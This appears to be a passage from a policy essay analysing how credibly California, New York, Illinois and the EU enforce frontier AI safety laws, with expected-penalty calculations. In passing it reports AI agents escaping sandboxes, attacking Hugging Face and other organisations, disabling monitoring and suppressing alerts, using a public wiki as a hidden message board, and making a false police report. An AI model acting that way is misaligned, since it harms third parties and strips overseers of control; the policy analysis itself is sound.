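Johnson also reports that, in the complaint, Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is true, OpenAI may not have feared the investigation, but a company that did fear it might also have withheld documents that could increase its liability. The high-income taxpayers in Minnesota may have reacted in a similar way to the certainty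 of an audit.

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and return money it obtained improperly. He is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would be $400,000 in total. If it instead counted each misled customer as a violation, and there were 400,000 of them, each defendant would owe $1 billion. The size of the penalty therefore depends far more on how the court counts violations than on the rate, and developers can't be sure in advance which method it will use.

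OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI took misalignment seriously and had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. He pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since July.

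### Does an old law strengthen a new one?

Other developers could see the lawsuit as a reason to fear SB 53 more. The same attorney general enforces both SB 53 and the Unfair Competition Law, and he has now shown he will sue one of the richest AI companies in his state. The Unfair Competition Law also covers gaps in SB 53, so a developer could still be sued over an incident that falls outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

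Developers could instead conclude that SB 53 is weak. It did not require a report when a model escaped and attacked another company, and Bonta's public case for his lawsuit relies on other laws. With strong evidence that OpenAI had broken its own framework, he could have sought up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, which is 400 times the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law. He may have doubted that he could prove such a breach, or he may be saving the claim for later.

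Critics had expected SB 53 to fall short. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local that SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and duties to prevent such losses of control. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told KQED after the incident that he still considered SB 53 strong but did not consider the work finished.

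Both readings can be right, because they concern different parts of the expected penalty. Suppose a developer started 2026 believing there was a 20% chance that Bonta was a tough regulator in the sense used earlier. It thinks there was a 30% chance that a tough attorney general would have acted publicly on the Midas Project's accusations by December, and a 5% chance that a weak one would have. Seeing no action, it lowers its estimate that Bonta is tough to 16%. If a tough attorney general is three times as likely as a weak one to sue over Hugging Face, the lawsuit then raises the estimate to 36%. If, as assumed earlier, tough regulators punish 90% of detected violations and weak ones 10%, w rises over the year from 0.26 to about 0.38.

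With a 30% chance of detection, the expected penalty for a single SB 53 violation would rise from $78,000 to about $115,000. These inputs are invented, except for the $1 million maximum. The lawsuit can make Bonta's threats more believable, but SB 53's fines may still be too small to change what developers do.

The OpenAI suit is also better evidence about some violations than others. Bonta acted after a publicised attack that harmed another company, so a developer that quietly skips a step in its own framework may reasonably think its risk of enforcement has hardly changed. An SB 53 action over the missing risk tiers would be much better evidence about that risk, even if the fine were small.

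Enforcement under general consumer law could also discourage candour. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's announcement that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as well as OpenAI research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If OpenAI had published less, Bonta would have had less to cite. New York employers faced a similar problem with their hiring audits. SB 53 can counteract the incentive to publish less only where it requires disclosure and a developer expects a penalty for leaving something out.

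### The private suit

SB 53 does not allow private parties to seek its penalties, but four advocacy groups have sued under the Unfair Competition Law. Their suit, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the AI arm of SpaceX as defendants. The plaintiffs include the consumer group Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI.

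They argue that the companies are building systems they can't control and have no realistic plan to prevent harm. Their examples go beyond OpenAI and include a false report that an Anthropic model made to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. They also quote the companies' executives on the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic's statement to investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI disaster.

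The groups are seeking a court order rather than penalties. An order restricting development could cost a developer far more than SB 53's maximum fine, though judges may hesitate to impose one on a whole industry. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must also show that they lost money or property, which advocacy groups may struggle to do.

The suit makes enforcement less dependent on Bonta. A settlement with him wouldn't end it, and a different attorney general couldn't withdraw it. It also forces developers that Bonta hasn't sued to defend themselves. But unlike Bonta, the plaintiffs can't issue investigative subpoenas before filing a case, so they began mainly with what journalists and the developers had made public.

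### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI slowed its work several times in the months after the attack. In July it paused a separate unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. In August it paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026).

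| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | State authorities |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Identifies its models as the attackers | |
| 4 August | | Attorneys general write to OpenAI |
| August | Pauses some work on Astra; on 21 August asks California to strengthen SB 53 | Alabama announces a subpoena |
| Early September | | California opens a formal investigation |
| 20 September | Pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | |
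| 30 September | | California serves its subpoena |
| 1 October | Ends the pause | |
| 16 November | | California sues |

Two of the pauses followed specific escapes, and the July pause came before the attorneys general wrote. This suggests that OpenAI was responding mostly to what its models had done. But the August and September pauses came while state officials were asking questions, so legal pressure could have been a second reason.

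SB 53's fines are a poor explanation, however. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". By Becker's condition, a company would not accept that expense and delay to avoid a fine of at most $1 million per violation, especially under a law that didn't require it to report the original incident.

The company had more to fear from another attack, which could have brought larger lawsuits, lost customers and trouble with investors. Bonta also had separate leverage over OpenAI through a binding agreement the company signed when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. A developer without such an agreement would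 have less reason to worry about Bonta.

OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 is harder to interpret. The company had lobbied against the law in 2025, but on 21 August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin reports that the proposal would require developers to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined narrowly as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

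A company that feared SB 53 would not usually ask for more duties under it unless it expected to comply more easily than its rivals. Darren Kimura, head of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could protect OpenAI from competition because smaller developers would have to spend heavily on staff and monitoring. OpenAI was already paying for such monitoring. Kimura added that the safeguards might still be necessary.

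The request is weak evidence about whether OpenAI believed the threat, because a company that thought the law would never be enforced could make the same request to improve its public image while giving up little. It does suggest that OpenAI wasn't worried about the extra penalties a broader law could bring, either because it expected to comply or because it expected lenient enforcement.

### New York and Illinois

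New York and Illinois can't penalise anyone before 1 January 2027, but their laws already affect what developers might expect in California. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis of a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". Because the three states impose similar duties, a developer needs only one set of safety documents, and abandoning it would expose the company to enforcement by three attorneys general instead of one.

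Suppose each attorney general independently has a 26% chance of punishing a violation that all three have detected. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.74³, or about 59%. The actual increase is likely to be somewhat smaller, because the three officials will watch each other's cases and may all wait for a court to rule in the first one. Even so, a developer can no longer rely on one official's reluctance to punish.

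Illinois may contribute most by helping to detect violations, because it alone requires independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that large developers there must also give employees an anonymous way to report concerns, update those employees every month and send summaries to officers and directors every quarter. Directors who receive these summaries will find it harder to claim later that they did not know about the concerns. New York has no whistleblower provisions, so its attorney general may have to rely more on evidence from elsewhere.

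The audits, which start in 2028, could also strengthen SB 53. If an auditor found that a developer had ignored its own framework, and the finding reached Bonta's office, California might have the evidence it now lacks. Developers may respond by writing frameworks that are easier to comply with. Until 2028, Illinois will have much the same trouble detecting violations as California.

### Whether Congress will override the states

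Developers have less reason to believe a state's threat if they expect Congress to override the law behind it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* warned in August 2026 that the federal government might challenge some state AI laws under Executive Order 14365 or override them under the White House's policy framework for AI.

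Congress also considered overriding state AI laws. In June two members of the House, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed doing so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that in September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but also override state laws.

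By 4 December the risk that Congress would override stronger state AI laws had receded. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, including a revised bill from Trahan, none of which would override those laws. None of the three had passed, and a later draft could bring back the override.

For most of 2026, a developer had reason to multiply the expected penalty by the chance that the state law would still apply when a case ended. A 50% chance would halve the expected penalty. This discount matters most for expensive, long-term duties. A company that already has a safety framework saves little by withdrawing it while it waits for Congress, but it might postpone hiring a large monitoring team until the law's future is clear.

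Uncertainty about Congress also gives the attorney general less reason to build a reputation. In the earlier example from Kreps and Wilson's model, reputation stopped mattering once a weak regulator valued the next case at less than a third of the present one. Suppose there is a 60% chance that SB 53 survives until the next case, and a 50% chance that the same attorney general is still in office. The next case is then worth 30% as much to him as the present one, which is below the cut-off. A developer that reasoned this way would expect him to sue only when a case was worth bringing regardless of its effect on his reputation.

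Bonta's use of older, general laws may partly solve this problem. An Act of Congress that overrode state AI statutes might leave general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance in force, depending on its wording. A reputation for using those laws against AI developers could therefore remain useful even if Congress overrode SB 53. Florida and Alabama, which have no frontier AI law, could also keep enforcing their general laws.

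## The European Union: the AI Office's record so far

The European Commission can fine a frontier developer hundreds of millions of euros, while California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and the US Congress can't override EU law. Yet by early December 2026, four months after gaining the power to fine, the Commission had gone less far in enforcement than California. It had asked companies for information and, according to press reports, was preparing its first formal investigations.

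Before August 2026, developers spent a year under legal duties that the Commission's AI Office could not yet enforce.

### A year of duties without fines

EUbusiness reported that, for that year, the AI Office planned to help providers comply, particularly those that adhered to the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Code is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can use it to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign at all.

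The signatures are weak evidence of whether developers believed the threat. A developer that expected fines had good reason to sign, since the Commission must consider such commitments when it sets a fine. But a developer that expected no enforcement could also sign for the good publicity and then do very little. Suppose 90% of developers that believe the threat would sign, and 70% of those that don't. An observer who initially put the chance that a developer believes the threat at 50% should then raise it to only 56% after seeing it sign.

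Meta's refusal to sign the Code is also ambiguous. A company that doesn't sign must meet the same duties in some other way, so Meta may have thought the Code required more than the Act does. X's decision to sign only one of the three chapters is a little more informative. The AI Office enforces the rules behind all three, so doubt about enforcement alone would have given X no reason to treat them differently. X probably objected to the content of the other two.

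Developers' disclosures are better evidence. The Act requires them to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used to train their models. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* described disclosures as vague and several major companies as slow to comply, although open-source providers such as Hugging Face had already published detailed summaries. By late August, many developers had still given only sketchy information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

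Anyone can check whether a summary exists, so these companies can't have expected a missing one to go unnoticed. They may have expected the Commission not to act. They may also have thought a detailed summary would cost them more than a fine, because copyright holders could use it in court. Some had no duty yet, since providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. That exception doesn't cover newer models, which include most of what frontier developers now sell.

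### The powers, from letters to fines

The table lists the Commission's main powers, roughly from mild to severe. For each, it shows what the Commission had publicly done with it by early December and what a regulator that didn't really want to punish anyone would lose by using it.

| Power | Use by early December 2026 | Cost to a reluctant regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | Requests to more than 30 companies in August, and to OpenAI and Anthropic in October | Low |
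| Evaluate a model and demand access to it (Article 92) | None announced | Scarce specialists, and embarrassment if they miss something |
| Order corrective measures (Article 93) | None announced | A possible court challenge |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | None announced | Complaints from every business that uses the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | None announced | Years of work, political trouble and the risk of losing in court |

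The Commission did little to make companies nervous before it gained these powers. Its page of answers for businesses, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes the office's first choice as "technical compliance dialogues", which are discussions with providers about managing risk. The page adds that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". The office would use its new powers where these discussions were not enough.

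Britain's breath-test law owed much of its early effect to publicity that made drivers overestimate their risk of being caught. The Commission may have been accurately describing a sensible plan when it told developers to expect its approach to continue, but it gave up some of that deterrent effect.

### The first requests for information

Reports give different dates for the first formal requests, but the Commission's own statements are consistent. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv in an interview published on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Some reports give 1 September, which is when the Commission discussed the requests with the press, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) shows.

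The Commission put the number of companies at more than 30. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, adds that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Euractiv, the figure counts companies that received questions about copyright, and some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety. The Commission didn't name the recipients, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta received a letter because it refused to sign the Code.

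The safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the training summary or had ignored informal enquiries.

Sending letters takes little effort, and a regulator that never intended to fine anyone could have sent the same ones. But how the Commission treats companies that don't answer would test its willingness to enforce the rules. It can send them a second request and fine those that ignore that one too. If a regulator wrote to 30 companies and then overlooked the missing replies, every company that hadn't replied would see its weakness, even if the public never heard about it.

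Virkkunen said that some providers had not received one of the August requests because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. Cornelißen reports that in September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request. A developer could conclude that informal cooperation would protect it from formal questions.

That protection ended for OpenAI and Anthropic in October. On 9 October dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies about cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped their control. The requests concerned the Hugging Face incident and an Anthropic model's intrusions into three organisations. The AI Office had already received documents that the companies volunteered but found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*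 (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These requests are a somewhat stronger signal than the August ones. The Commission named two powerful companies, described a specific problem and rejected their first answers, so dropping the matter would be embarrassing.

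Bloomberg then reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Until the Commission opens a case, anonymous officials can raise the prospect of an investigation to see how a company reacts, and the Commission can later deny that it ever intended one.

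An actual investigation would be credible evidence that the Commission is willing to enforce the Act, partly because the Commission might lose. A regulator that only wanted to look tough would probably choose an easier case. The Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat them as failures to assess risk during internal research. If the EU courts rejected that argument, developers would learn that they can avoid a fine under the Act even if a model does serious damage in testing.

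### Finding violations

The AI Office relies on developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and it has already had reason to ask whether they do. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but a spokesman wouldn't say when it had arrived. Cornelißen cites one press account that says OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks.

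The Commission did not give a date that would show whether the report was late. If it was, this could be a known violation that the Commission has so far left unpunished; otherwise, the self-reporting rule worked.

The same uncertainty applies to lawmaker Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Euractiv links to another of its articles, which reports that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act. Both can be true if the notice came after the post, in which case the reporting rule did not inform the Commission any earlier than the public. The complaint is evidence of how likely the Commission is to detect violations, not of whether it would punish those it found.

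The Commission has also opened three channels for tip-offs. The first, launched in November 2025, lets employees, contractors, shareholders and managers report their companies, anonymously if they wish (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). In August 2026 the AI Office added a tool for complaints about AI systems it supervises, and a channel for "downstream providers", the businesses that build products on someone else's model. People using these two channels must identify themselves, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

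That requirement may discourage the best-informed complainants, since a small company that depends on a developer's model has obvious reasons not to accuse the developer by name. But a downstream complaint helps deterrence a little, because it makes dropping a case more awkward for the Commission. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the Commission runs evaluations and fining cases, the Commission must let such a complainant give its views before closing a case that its complaint started. A business that has paid for lawyers and risked angering its supplier is unlikely to stay quiet at that point.

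These channels cost little to run, and a weak regulator might welcome them as a visible sign of activity. They matter more because they can raise d, the chance of detection. A developer that conceals an incident has to consider that any employee who knows about it might report it.

### Evaluating a model with a small staff

Before August 2026 the Commission could examine a model only if its developer agreed. Anthropic offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and by September ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Companies that thought the Commission's new power was empty could have refused such access. They also had other reasons to grant it, since the agency might find flaws they had missed.

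The new regulation lets the Commission require access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers it runs on, including every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators were doing, so the developer couldn't easily prepare its model for the tests they run.

It is less clear whether the AI Office has enough people to use such access. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. Two days later, a Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures: 38 people in the AI safety team, 34 in regulation and compliance, and 145 in the whole office. In an earlier parliamentary reply, reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen said the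 safety unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds.

By any of these counts, the unit could examine a few developers closely, but not all of them. Suppose the Commission investigated OpenAI and Anthropic at once and assigned eight of the 36 evaluators to each case. That would leave 20 to cover all the other providers that sell a general-purpose model in Europe. Other developers might reasonably lower their estimate of d while those cases lasted.

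The regulation lets the Commission hire independent experts to help the unit with an evaluation, and the Commission can appoint members of its 60-person scientific panel without a competition. But these experts can't decide whether to open a case, and staff still have to turn their findings into evidence that holds up in court. A hurried first evaluation could also do harm, as ineffective audits did in the laboratory experiment on tax.

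The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office's enforcement work, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Hiring staff is a costlier signal than sending letters because staff have to be paid every year. But the Commission has only asked for the extra people so far, and a refusal would give developers evidence of how much support the office has.

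### Corrections, recalls and the time limit for fines

If an evaluation found a problem, the Commission could order the developer to fix it. Cornelißen explains that a "structured dialogue" normally comes first, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Binding commitments are easier to enforce than a general duty to reduce risk, and under the new regulation the Commission can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks them. A settlement with precise commitments would therefore raise w, the chance of punishment after detection, for that developer's next violation, even though it could look like a way for both sides to avoid a fight.

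The most drastic step the Commission can take is to keep a model off the market. In an emergency, it can do this as an interim measure before opening proceedings, if the evidence points at first sight to an infringement and there is a risk of serious damage.

Europe's dependence on American models makes that threat harder to believe. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on national security grounds, and the Commission had to work out how this affected European users. Virkkunen said the dispute "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). The Commission might hesitate to cut off the same users itself after complaining of being exposed to sudden American decisions.

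The episode could slightly strengthen the threat of a recall in the longer run. Cornelißen advises European businesses to treat a model's availability in the EU as a separate risk and to build their software so they can switch models easily. If enough of them do, a recall will disrupt fewer people, and developers will have less reason to think the Commission would never dare order one.

A fine takes longer to impose. After sending its preliminary findings, the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages. These limits still allow a quick case, so any delay will come mostly from gathering evidence and from the Commission's caution.

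The regulation, in force since 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, also gives the Commission five years after a violation ends to impose a fine. Each information request, demand for model access, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. If a violation ended on 1 March 2027, the Commission would have until March 2032. A request for documents in March 2030 would extend this to March 2035, and further steps could extend it to March 2037 at the latest, unless the case went to court, which could extend it further.

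A developer therefore can't avoid a fine by prolonging talks with the Commission, and a first year without a fine doesn't rule out a later one. A missing training summary is probably a continuing violation, so the five years wouldn't begin until the developer published one. But the long limit also removes a deadline that might have forced a reluctant Commission to act. A distant fine also deters less. At the 10% discount rate used earlier, a €300 million fine in ten years is equivalent to about €116 million today.

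The Commission is also preparing similar rules for AI systems, as distinct from models. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft that the Commission published for comment on 12 October and planned to adopt by the end of the year. The draft covers systems built by the same company as the underlying model, which seem to include ChatGPT, and systems built into the largest online platforms.

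This paperwork is weak evidence that the Commission is willing to punish developers, because the Act required it to write procedural rules and even a weak regulator would have written some. Without those rules, however, the Commission could not have fined a developer without risking a court challenge to its procedure.

### Delays in Europe and pressure from Washington

On 8 July 2026, 25 days before the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply, the EU adopted amendments postponing them. The amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, moved the deadline for systems such as those used in hiring from August 2026 to December 2027. For high-risk systems inside regulated products, the new deadline is August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A company that had spent heavily to meet the original deadline would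 have done better to wait.

The Omnibus delay gives frontier developers more reason to doubt EU deadlines for duties that have not yet started than to doubt the duties already in force. The Omnibus did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which began on schedule. It also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and gave the AI Office new powers to inspect the AI systems it supervises and impose daily penalties. Lawmakers would probably not have expanded the office's job if they had wanted to weaken it.

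The slow progress of national authorities is even weaker evidence, because the Commission doesn't need them to fine OpenAI or Google over a general-purpose model. These authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had reportedly told the Commission which body would act as their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025.

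American pressure is a more direct problem. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". His complaint wasn't about the AI Act, but most frontier developers are American, so fining one of them would risk the same reaction. A trade dispute could hurt European carmakers and farmers who have nothing to do with AI, and their governments would complain to the Commission.

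This gives developers a reason to expect a lower w. It also means they would learn more from a fine, because a weak regulator would be especially unwilling to impose one. The pressure may have eased since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. According to Uuk's newsletter, the Financial Times reported that the EU then renewed its push for a global agreement on AI. Negotiators who want Washington's cooperation might prefer to postpone a fine on an American company, even if they no longer fear retaliation.

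### A sound first case or a lesson in waiting

One argument for patience is that the office needs a strong first case. Developers have good lawyers, the Act is new, and its application to models in testing is disputed. A court could annul a hasty first fine, as an Italian court annulled the privacy fine on OpenAI. The office has learned from months of discussions how companies assess risk, and it will need that knowledge to show where one of them fell short. The October requests also suggest that it will move to formal steps when cooperation fails.

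Cooperation can also give regulators information that a frightened company would withhold, as OpenAI allegedly did in California. A developer may volunteer more if it expects the AI Office to help it comply, although OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered too little to satisfy the Office.

Supporters of faster action think companies will form their habits in the meantime. Before August, researchers and campaign groups wrote to the Commission, urging it to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". By her measure, that period runs until early February 2027. In November a second letter, whose signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, called on EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations,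 market removal and fines.

Experience with the GDPR partly supports this argument, because the website industry settled on its own reading of the law while regulators held back. AI developers have already had more than a year to settle on how little a training summary can contain.

Under the invented figures from the theory section, if the Commission opened no case in the first year, to August 2027, the chance that it was tough would fall from 20% to 11%, and the expected penalty would drop from €23 million to €17 million. If it opened one, the expected penalty would rise to about €40 million. Waiting a year would therefore lower the expected penalty by less than opening a case would raise it, which is a reason to wait if the extra time makes the case much more likely to succeed.

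But the Commission can move faster on some cases than on others. The escaped agents raise hard questions about what the Act covers, and a rushed decision could be a serious mistake. Missing training summaries raise far fewer hard questions, because the duty to publish them has applied to new models since August 2025, anyone can check whether a company has complied, and the Commission has already written to those that hadn't. If some of those companies still haven't published a summary by the spring, the need to build a careful case would not easily explain the lack of a penalty.

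## Where the comparison with ordinary legal deterrence fails for AI developers

Suppose that in spring 2027 the Commission fines a developer over a missing training summary, the courts uphold the fine, and every other developer concludes that the Commission will punish any violation it finds. In the expected-penalty formula, w would then be 1. Evidence from drivers, taxpayers and paper mills suggests that people change their behavior when they believe a threat this firmly. Frontier developers differ from all of these groups, and some of the differences would weaken even a threat that developers fully believed.

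### Fines measured against revenue

OpenAI's annualized revenue, a recent period's sales projected over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million, SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, about every ten and a half minutes. The European maximum penalty, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

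Article 101 of the AI Act bases the maximum fine on turnover in the preceding financial year, so the limit is small relative to a fast-growing company's current revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. If it grew at a steady rate, the company took in about $3.6 billion that year. A fine imposed in 2026 could then be no more than about $110 million, assuming that the relevant year is the one before the decision, as in EU competition cases. By the end of October 2026, annualized revenue had reached about $81 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), which made $110 million about half a day's sales. The limit will be much higher in 2027, when it will be based on 2026 revenue.

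A developer's maximum fine also depends on how it counts revenue. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that when a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. If OpenAI used Anthropic's method, its revenue would be about $70 billion and its maximum fine $2.1 billion.

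A developer's gain from breaking a rule is harder to estimate. On 30 November Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a delay of this length "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

You and Bye's figures allow a rough estimate of the profit a company would lose from a six-week delay. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, an average of about $1 billion a week for each company. If the delay set this growth back by six weeks, the company's annualized revenue would be $6 billion lower than otherwise, and it would lose $6 billion in sales over a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, gives the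 company's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter as 11%. At that margin, the lost profit would be $660 million, or $165 million if the company caught up within three months.

With a 30% chance of detection and certain punishment, a $1.5 billion fine has an expected cost of $450 million. That would deter a developer that stood to gain $165 million, but not one that stood to gain $660 million. The estimate of the gain is crude, because new models did not cause all of the revenue growth, and OpenAI's annualized revenue didn't grow at all in October and November. Under SB 53, though, the expected cost of one violation would be only the $300,000 calculated earlier, which is so far below both gains that refining the estimate would not close the gap.

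Few of the duties now in force require a developer to delay a release by six weeks. Writing a training summary or publishing risk tiers takes a few people a few days, so a fairly small fine might be enough to secure compliance if the developer believed it would be imposed and had no other reason to keep the information private. Fines of the present size are better suited to getting developers to produce documents than to getting them to delay a release.

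### What a developer could lose besides the fine

The Commission can also take a model off the market. If a developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, losing all its EU sales for 55 days would reduce its revenue by as much as the maximum fine. Customers who switched to a competitor might not come back.

In June, a US government order restricted two of Anthropic's models to US citizens. Anthropic had no way to check users' citizenship, so it shut everyone out for about 19 days, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic Reveals a New Risk for AI Investors*, an investor newsletter that cites Wired. A national security order is weak evidence of how willing the Commission would be to do the same, but developers can no longer assume that governments will always leave a leading model on sale.

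A court order could cost a developer more than a fine. California has asked for one against OpenAI, and if it made the company change how it tests or trains its models, the delay alone might cost more than any civil penalty in the case.

Investors also put pressure on developers. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after a sale that raised $81 billion. If a listed developer were worth $1 trillion, a 1% fall in its share price would cost its owners $10 billion, several times the largest fine available under any of the four laws. Nobody knows whether a first fine would cause such a fall. Investors might even be relieved if they had expected something worse.

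*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's prospectus, which warns investors of possible "disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on safety. This warning is poor evidence that Anthropic believes the threats in the four laws. Companies list every risk they can think of so that shareholders can't sue them for leaving one out, and the risk here is punishment for being too outspoken about safety, not for neglecting it.

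### Harm too large to pay for

A company can't pay more than it has, so if it could cause more harm than it could pay for, the threat of having to pay gives it too little reason to be careful. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article.

A developer's ability to pay isn't a problem for the fines in the four laws. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion in October, before the share sale added $81 billion. Ability to pay becomes a problem when a disaster could cost more than the developer owns. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

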